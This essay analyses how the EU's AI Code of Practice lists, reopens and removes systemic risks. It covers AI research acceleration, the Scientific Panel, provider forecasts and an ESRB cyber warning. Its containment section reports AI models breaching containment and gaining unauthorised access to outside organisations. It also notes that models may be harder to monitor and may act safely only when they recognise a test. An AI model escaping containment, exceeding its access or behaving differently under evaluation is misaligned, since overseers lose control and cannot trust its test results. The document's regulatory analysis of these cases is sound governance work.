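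Anthropic's safety policy has a threshold for dramatic acceleration, set at roughly twice the fastest pace before AI contributed much. Cotra thought the company had already crossed it. In an amended securities filing on 10 November, Anthropic said it had met the threshold, basing this on what it expected from future models.

A model can cross an early warning threshold without causing harm. In METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), the reviewers agreed that catastrophic risks from Anthropic's July models were low, though they thought the models had plausibly crossed such a threshold. But faster research gives developers less time to notice that a model is unsafe and makes test results go out of date sooner. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, notes that METR saw no obvious bottleneck that would stop further acceleration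 over the next year.

The listing rule can't assess this candidate as a separate risk, because the candidate has no *H* apart from the harms it makes more likely. That supports the EU's decision to place it under loss of control instead of giving it a separate entry. But a provider could then assess loss of control without measuring how fast its own research was accelerating. A specific duty to measure this would add little work, since companies already hold the data. It is also becoming urgent, because Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues warn in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026) that the relevant capabilities are getting harder to measure.

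### Demonstrated harm or a credible pathway?

The evidence on all five candidates leaves room for a recurring disagreement about when regulators should list a risk. Some people think regulators should wait until the harm has happened, or at least until experiments have demonstrated it. Others think a credible account of how the harm could happen is enough.

Those who want demonstrated harm before a risk is listed can point out that experts predicted the 2025 trial badly, and that virologists did worst. Causal pathways can magnify such mistakes. If an analyst overestimates each of six steps by a factor of two, the final estimate is 64 times too high, even though no single number looks absurd. People who believe in a danger can also always say that the next model will be the dangerous one, so no result counts against them. If regulators accepted that argument, they could not rule out any risk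 and would have no way to choose between risks.

The International AI Safety Report 2026, as summarised in CADE's *Second International AI Safety Report 2026 warns of expanding capabilities*, describes people already being harmed by scams, blackmail and fake intimate images. Money and expertise devoted to hypothetical epidemics can't help those victims. Duties based on speculative risks also favour the largest companies, which can afford to comply, and history suggests that officials rarely remove an entry once it is listed. On this view, a regulator who waits for evidence will make fewer mistakes and will know what kind of harm the rules are meant to prevent.

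Those who accept a credible pathway reply that some harms can be demonstrated only by a catastrophe. Nobody can run a trial of an engineered epidemic, and years without one are weak evidence against a risk of 1 percent a year. Even where experiments are possible, the technology changes so fast that a regulator who waits for the results will always be regulating an earlier generation of models. The biology trial ended in August 2025 and its results came out in February 2026. By November other researchers were reporting that newer models gave better advice.

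Waiting for more evidence also gives providers a reason to keep what they have secret, or not to look for more, and they hold much of the evidence. Experts may never agree, either. Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues (2026), in *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management*, attribute the lack of stable scientific consensus to the pace of technological change, which shows no sign of slowing. An investigation under the EU's Code that finds nothing costs companies some money, but the regulator still learns something from it.

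The second position is more convincing for severe and irreversible harms, because waiting is far worse than running a few unnecessary tests. But it needs a safeguard against scenarios that no evidence could disprove. Parry and colleagues show how one might work. They asked forecasters how various results from a future trial would change their estimates. If 25 percent of people with models succeeded, compared with 5 percent without, the median estimate of the probability of a major outbreak would rise to 0.7 percent. A regulator could similarly require anyone proposing an entry to name the weakest step in the pathway, the test that would examine it, and the result that would count against listing.

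The first position is better for harms that are frequent and reversible. Evidence of such harms appears quickly, so a regulator loses little by waiting for it and can correct mistakes along the way. By that standard, discrimination has a good claim to a place on the EU's list because it has a long record of harm. Large-scale manipulation of public opinion has a weaker claim, because the harm would mostly build up slowly and in public view, and researchers have not yet documented it at anywhere near the scale the Code describes.

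## When should the list be reopened, and by whom?

Much of the evidence on these five candidates is newer than the Code, which dates from July 2025. Somebody has to decide when new evidence justifies reopening the list. EU law offers several ways to reopen it, which differ in who can start them and whether companies have to agree.

### The legal routes

The most direct route is to revise the Code. Under Article 56(8) of the AI Act, the AI Office encourages and facilitates the Code's review and adaptation. The European Commission promises in its *General FAQ* to review the Code at least every two years, and says that new technology, changes in the risks, or experience with applying the Act could prompt an update. It will then invite signatories to sign the new text. Signatories can withdraw from the Code at any time, so a fifth specified risk would bind only the companies that accepted it.

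Refusing would have disadvantages, though. A provider outside the Code has to prove in some other way that it complies with the Act, and can expect more requests for information and for access to its models. The Commission can also reassess whether the Code is adequate, according to CADE's *EU Commission endorses General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*. If it decided that the four-risk version was no longer adequate, a signature on that version would lose most of its value. The Commission hasn't explained in its FAQ what happens to a company that prefers the old text, and it should settle this before the first revision.

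Guidance is quicker because nobody has to sign it. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, signatories have already agreed to interpret the safety chapter in line with the AI Office's guidance. The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) clarifies the Code without rewriting it. The Code tells providers to assign four kinds of responsibility for risk, including oversight and assurance. The report interprets this requirement using its wording, related laws and its purpose, then turns that interpretation into a checklist.

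The AI Office could publish something similar on loss of control, explaining whether a model that leaves its test environment for an hour meets the definition. It could hardly add a fifth specified risk this way, because a company could fairly object that the interpretation imposed a duty it had never agreed to.

Under Article 90, the Scientific Panel can send the AI Office a qualified alert if it has reason to suspect that a model poses a concrete, identifiable risk at EU level, or that a model meets the conditions for the systemic-risk rules. The alert must state the facts and the panel's reasons. The Commission may then demand information or evaluate the model. An alert concerns a particular model, so it can't change the list. But signatories must consider relevant information from the panel and the AI Office when they search for unlisted risks, so an alert about one model could lead every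 signatory to examine the same hazard.

| Route | Who starts it | Who has to agree | What it can change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Revision of the Code | AI Office | Each signatory, for itself | The four specified risks |
| Guidance | AI Office | Nobody | How signatories interpret existing entries |
| Qualified alert | Scientific Panel | The Commission, if it is to act | Scrutiny of a particular model |
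| Amendment of the Act | Commission | Parliament and member states | The definition of systemic risk |

Amending the Act need not be slow. According to the Council of the European Union's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), member states' representatives confirmed a compromise in May 2026 on a 2025 proposal to simplify the Act. Legislators can evidently move quickly when they want lighter rules, but it would be unwise to count on the same speed for a new duty.

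### Article 7 has a rule for removal

The Act has more careful rules for changing its list of high-risk uses, Annex III, than the Code has for systemic risks. Under Article 7, as adopted in 2024, the Commission can add a use if it falls within one of the annex's eight areas and poses a risk at least as great as that of the uses already listed. The Commission must consider eleven factors, including documented harm, how many people the use could affect, whether they can avoid it, and whether the damage can be reversed. Parliament or the member states can block the change.

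To remove a use, the Commission must show that the use no longer poses a significant risk and that removing it would not lower the overall level of protection under EU law. The Code has criteria for deciding whether a risk is systemic but no test for removing a specified risk.

In 2025, the chairs of the Code took discrimination off the mandatory list partly because they thought other laws dealt with it better. A rule like Article 7's would have required them to show that people would be just as well protected afterwards, which would have been difficult given the gaps CDT found in those laws.

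Article 7 is less flexible than the Code's definition of systemic risk when an unexpected risk appears. The Commission can't use Article 7 to add a use outside the eight areas, however dangerous, and has to ask legislators to add a new area instead.

### What the chairs asked for

The chairs and vice-chairs who wrote the Code's safety chapter expected it to become outdated. They attached recommendations on reviewing the Code to the *Third Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, and repeated them in a statement with the final text in July 2025.

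They wanted the Commission to publish a mechanism for updates at the same time as the Code. It would include regular reviews, such as every two years, that took less work than the nine months they had spent on the original. The Commission adopted the two-year interval but has said only that the AI Office "may propose a streamlined process" for the updates.

No formal review of Appendix 1, which contains the list, appears to have begun. The European Commission still described the review as a future event in a Q&A last updated on 20 July 2026, and did not mention one in its account of the Scientific Panel's meeting that November. The review is not overdue, because the deadline is July 2027, two years after the Code's publication.

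The chairs also wanted emergency updates that could take effect immediately, "in very rare and exceptional cases". The Commission's procedure does not provide for these, since every signatory gets to consider a new text first. A voluntary code could include emergency updates only if companies agreed to them in advance, and few would accept an open-ended power to impose them. They might let the AI Office require an initial assessment of a new risk for a limited period, say six months. The requirement would then lapse unless signatories accepted a permanent entry, much as a temporary drug ban lapses in the United States.

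Their third proposal was a technical foresight unit. They noticed that the AI Office's staff constantly faced urgent deadlines, so it was "nobody's job" to follow the frontier of AI development and work out what it meant for the Office. The AI Office has since started doing at least part of this work. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reports that it presented a survey of capabilities, incidents and the automation of AI research to the Act's Advisory Forum on 16 November. Two days later, the Commission gave a similar briefing to the AI Board, which represents member states. These briefings are useful, but they don't free any staff from urgent work, which was the purpose of a separate unit.

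The chairs backed a call for 100 staff in the AI Office's safety unit and 200 for the Act as a whole. In October 2026, the Commission still faced criticism over the pace and resourcing of enforcement, according to *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112*. *The EU AI Act Newsletter* also reports that technical staff at the UK's AI Security Institute responded to Anthropic's Mythos model within six days by publishing thorough tests of its hacking ability. The institute relies on companies' goodwill for access, whereas the AI Office can demand it.

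### The Scientific Panel

The Commission opened its call for members of the Scientific Panel in June 2025 and established the panel on 1 June 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert's *European Commission closes consultation on selection of experts for scientific panel*. Providers' duties had started in August 2025, so for ten months no panel existed that could send a qualified alert.

The panel has 60 members, who serve renewable 24-month terms in a personal capacity. The Act requires them to be independent of AI providers, and the European Commission publishes their declarations of interest. Most are academics, and the others work for public bodies, independent research organisations or civil society groups. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh is the chair and Nicolas Moës the vice-chair.

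A ban on working for providers doesn't remove every conflict of interest. Marius Hobbhahn, for example, co-founded Apollo Research, which has tested models in partnership with OpenAI. An evaluator needs companies' cooperation to do such work, so it has some reason to stay on good terms with them. If the panel excluded all such people, it would lose much of its practical knowledge. IARC's compromise, which lets experts with a conflict speak but not vote, would suit a decision about a particular company's model.

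Yoshua Bengio and Matthias Samwald, who each chaired a group that drafted the Code, are also members of the panel. They know better than almost anyone why the list looks as it does. But they would be reviewing their own work if the panel advised on revising it, so other members should lead in judging whether the four original choices were right.

The panel advises the AI Office on which models pose systemic risks and how to evaluate them, helps national authorities, and sends alerts, but it can't change the list or order a company to do anything. In its first six months it mostly dealt with that summer's loss-of-control incidents. It held a special meeting on 9 October about those incidents, the difficulty of monitoring new models, and recursive self-improvement (AI systems improving their own successors). It then contributed questions to the AI Office's requests to OpenAI and Anthropic,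 according to the European Commission's *AI Act scientific panel holds second regular meeting*. The Commission's account mentions no qualified alert.

At the November meeting, members discussed the scope of their initial work on evaluations, cyber risk, harmful manipulation and "socio-technical risks", CBRN risks, and loss of control. These are the Code's four risks with small additions. This division is efficient because the AI Office needs advice on the risks its enforcement covers. But a panel organised around the current list will mostly produce evidence about the risks already on it. The Commission also invited members to suggest topics, and a standing group on unlisted risks would be a good suggestion.

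The Advisory Forum, which represents companies, academics and civil society, may partly compensate. In November its members considered AI companions as a topic for future advice, which could cover the harms to mental health that the Code doesn't specify. They also elected Laura Lázaro Cabrera, who had criticised the chairs for making discrimination optional, as one of two co-chairs. The forum's advice isn't binding, but critics of the list now have a regular audience.

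### Forecasts from the companies

According to the European Commission, the providers that signed the Code set up their own taskforce, chaired by the AI Office, to help them apply it consistently. CADE's *Fourth GPAI Signatory Taskforce meeting discusses AI safety and copyright obligations* reports that on 17 July 2026 the AI Office presented ways to learn about risks from how people use a model after release. Participants also discussed "marginal-risk" clauses, under which a company might proceed with a more capable model because a competitor had already deployed an unsafe one. The AI Office said companies should use these clauses only in exceptional circumstances.

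The taskforce could also help decide when to reopen the list, because signatories already have to make the necessary forecasts. Under Measure 1.1 of the Code, a provider defines tiers for a systemic risk, then estimates when it will have a model that exceeds the highest tier any of its models has reached. The estimate can be a range of dates or a probability distribution. The provider must explain its assumptions and may draw on forecasts made jointly with other providers. If the AI Office pooled these estimates twice a year, it could start a review before a dangerous capability arrived.

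The AI Office should pay most attention to the earliest credible date, because the pooled figure can be much later. Suppose five providers expect to cross the same tier in 3, 12, 15, 18 and 24 months. The average is 14.4 months, but the public would face the risk in three.

The more serious problem is that the companies supplying the forecasts are the ones a new duty would affect. A provider could forecast slow progress to postpone scrutiny, or rapid progress to attract investors. The AI Office can't ignore what companies tell it, because nobody outside has the same information about unreleased models. But it can record each company's forecasts and compare them with what happened, ask outside forecasters the same questions, and use its powers to examine the test results behind a surprising answer. Release plans are commercially sensitive, so companies will probably be more candid if they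 report to the AI Office individually and see only the combined results.

A provider only has to estimate dates for risks that already have tiers, so even honest forecasts can't reveal a new risk, though they can show that a known one is growing faster than expected.

### A warning from financial regulators

The European Systemic Risk Board (ESRB) watches for threats to the EU's whole financial system. Its General Board rated systemic cyber risk "elevated" in March 2026 and "severe" in June, according to the ESRB's *Frontier AI models could strain cyber resilience in the financial system* (2026).

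The ESRB explained its reasons in its *Warning on systemic cyber risks stemming from frontier artificial intelligence models*, adopted on 25 June 2026. Software makers usually have about 90 days to fix a newly discovered flaw before it becomes public. Human experts used to need days or weeks to turn a flaw into a working attack, but the best models can do it in minutes or hours. Banks also test each fix before installing it, to check that it won't break anything. If models find many critical flaws at once, a bank may have to choose between staying exposed and installing fixes it hasn't properly tested.

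The response was fast by the standards of the other lists. The ESRB published the warning on 7 July, and the same day the European Central Bank published a letter to the largest banks, which had until 31 October to draw up plans. The EU's three financial supervisory authorities followed with a joint statement on 31 July (A&O Shearman, *ESAs statement on mitigating ICT risks from frontier AI models*, 2026).

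Part of the explanation is that the General Board reviews risks every quarter, so it didn't need a disaster or a special decision to reopen the subject. It also rates each risk separately. At the same meeting, it judged that macro-financial risks had eased (ESRB, *Outcomes of the 62nd General Board meeting*, 2026), so the higher cyber rating didn't just reflect general pessimism.

But the ESRB could act quickly partly because its warning isn't binding. It has no authority over AI providers, and relied on banking supervisors to turn its concerns into demands on banks. When the AI Office adds a specified risk, companies take on expensive duties, so they can reasonably expect more consultation. The warning also contains no numerical threshold between "elevated" and "severe", so outsiders can follow the argument but can't check whether the same evidence would have produced the same rating if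 AI hacking had been out of the news.

Cyber offence was already on the EU's list, but the ESRB's warning was a reason to reconsider the wording, which covers only sophisticated, large-scale attacks. The ESRB worried about two events that would not be attacks: an outage at several banks that had rushed to install fixes, and a failure at one of the few AI providers on which those banks all depended.

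### The containment incidents

OpenAI's break-in at Hugging Face was one of two incidents that worried the AI Office in the summer of 2026. In the other, a recent Anthropic model gained unauthorised access to three outside organisations, according to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), which summarises reporting by Euronews. The site also reports that the AI Office sent its requests after deciding that the documents the companies had volunteered were insufficient.

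The Commission's public response escalated slowly. On 11 September its spokesperson Thomas Regnier told the companies to "get their house in order" and pointed out that the Commission could restrict, withdraw or recall a model (Cornelißen, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*, 2026). By 9 October, more than two months after OpenAI confirmed the Hugging Face break-in, the Commission had demanded information from both companies (dpa-AFX, *KI-Angriffe*, 2026). In November it asked for more information, including whether new models are becoming technically harder to monitor.

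The questions show how little the AI Office knew. It asked about every time a model had breached containment, whether any of the breaches had affected the EU, and what the companies had changed as a result. Without a full count, nobody could tell whether the two known incidents were rare accidents or part of a larger problem.

The AI Office's authority was also in doubt. Euronews asked whether the Act covers a model that escapes from a test environment, in *EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026), and Constantin (2026) reported in *'AI must remain under human direction'* that lawyers disagreed about how far the Act reaches. Much of the Act applies when a company places a model on the market, but a model can escape before then, and a recall would not help with an unreleased model.

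The Code goes further. Its signatories accept that they should assess risks throughout a model's life, including during development before release. This helps with the companies that signed, but a voluntary commitment is a weaker basis for enforcement than a clear legal duty.

Loss of control was on the list throughout, so a faster revision procedure would not have led the AI Office to ask its questions any sooner. The Office lacked information, and possibly jurisdiction. The incidents do give it two reasons to clarify the existing entry. A company could argue that a brief escape that staff stopped doesn't meet the Code's definition. The entry could also say more about monitoring, since people can hardly control a model if they can't tell what it is doing.

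### Calendars and triggers

A fixed review schedule guarantees that somebody looks at the list even when nothing dramatic has happened. This matters most for slow harms such as discrimination, which may never produce a single event that forces a review.

The drawback of scheduled reviews is delay. If evidence of a new hazard is equally likely to appear at any time, the average wait for the next review is half the interval between reviews. The regulator then needs time to write and agree on the new entry. For this step, the table uses nine months if the process is like the original drafting and three months if it is lighter.

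| Interval between reviews | Time to write the entry | Average delay | Longest delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| 24 months | 9 months | 21 months | 33 months |
| 24 months | 3 months | 15 months | 27 months |
| 12 months | 3 months | 9 months | 15 months |
| 3 months | 3 months | 4.5 months | 6 months |

Shortening the drafting from nine months to three would save as much time on average as replacing the current two-yearly reviews with yearly ones. This assumes that officials keep to the schedule, but the US agencies responsible for dangerous pathogens did not keep to theirs.

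Event triggers avoid most of the wait. A regulator might start a review when a provider reports a containment breach, when a model scores above a set threshold on a dangerous task, or when the Scientific Panel sends an alert. Some events may attract more attention than the information they provide warrants. Writing the triggers in advance helps, because officials then have to act on a test result that meets the conditions even if no newspaper reported it, and can decline to act on a scandal that doesn't meet them.

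Triggers still work best for risks that people already measure. Nobody can set a trigger score for a danger that nobody has thought of, and a company willing to break the reporting rules can hide an incident. Calendar reviews and triggers therefore catch different omissions, and the ESRB uses a form of both. It assesses risks every quarter, which takes few resources, and issues a warning only when the assessment justifies one. An AI regulator could likewise regrade the evidence far more often than it changes companies' duties.

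### What frequent changes cost

Each new version of the list requires providers to revise their safety frameworks, record why they changed them, hire evaluators for unfamiliar subjects, and design new tests. When definitions keep changing, researchers can no longer compare this year's results with last year's. Each new version also gives every signatory an occasion to leave.

These costs are probably modest next to the harms at stake. Suppose each revision costs ten providers €1 million each. Yearly revisions would then cost €5 million a year more than revisions every two years. In the earlier example, duties costing €20 million a year avert 10 percent of a €50 billion harm. If that harm has a 1 percent chance of occurring each year, listing it averts €50 million of expected harm a year, or €30 million after the cost of the duties. Yearly reviews would list it six months sooner on average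 than reviews every two years, which is worth €15 million. The yearly reviews would pay for themselves if a hazard like this appeared at least once every three years.

The result depends heavily on the guesses, and a hazard one-tenth as likely would not justify its duties at all. Still, it suggests that companies have a stronger case against badly prepared changes than against frequent ones. A provider can plan for a review every spring, but not for an entry that is added after a week of bad news coverage and takes effect at once, so the chairs were right to want emergency updates to be rare.

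### Taking a risk off the list

Regulators need to be able to remove entries from the list, because otherwise they will become reluctant to add them and because removal frees testers for other work. The decision is difficult when a listed risk has caused no harm for years, since the required safeguards may be the only reason.

A risk that looks negligible can be worth keeping on the list, so the regulator has to estimate what would happen without the listing. Suppose that the yearly probability of a €50 billion harm is 0.05 percent with safeguards in place, and that the safeguards block 95 percent of the harm. Without them, the probability would be 0.05 ÷ (1 − 0.95), or 1 percent. Some companies would drop their safeguards after delisting. If those companies accounted for a tenth of the risk, the overall probability would rise by a tenth of 0.95 percentage points, or 0.095 points. Delisting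 would then save €20 million in duties but add €47.5 million a year in expected harm.

A lack of recorded incidents therefore can't by itself justify removing a risk from the list, and neither can good results from a model with its safeguards on. It would also be a mistake to remove a risk because cheap models now pose it too, though a literal reading of the Act's definition supports doing so.

Better evidence comes from testing a model with its safeguards removed, inside the company and under tight security. If that model gives novices no meaningful help with a weapon, the safeguards aren't what keeps the risk low. The result would apply only to that generation of models, so it would justify pausing the full duties, with a simple test for each new model, rather than permanently removing the risk from the list. The method works less well for loss of control, because a model that recognises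 the test may behave safely even without its safeguards.

Evidence can also come from outside the AI industry. The ESRB expects frontier models to strengthen banks' defences over the next few years. If banks could reliably fix flaws faster than attackers using the best models could exploit them, regulators would have a case for lighter duties on cyber offence. Researchers may also find that a step in the causal pathway doesn't work, as they did with saccharin.

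Somebody also has to ask for the removal. Providers will ask when a duty costs them enough, so useless entries that cost them little are easy to overlook. Providers also hold most of the evidence, including the tests on unprotected models. The AI Office could let a company propose a removal if it hands over all its results on that risk, good and bad. The Office could then ask the Scientific Panel to review them. Article 7's requirement that overall protection must not fall would be a sensible final test. A delisted AI risk would also need a backstop like the one for Brucella, such as a continuing duty to report incidents.
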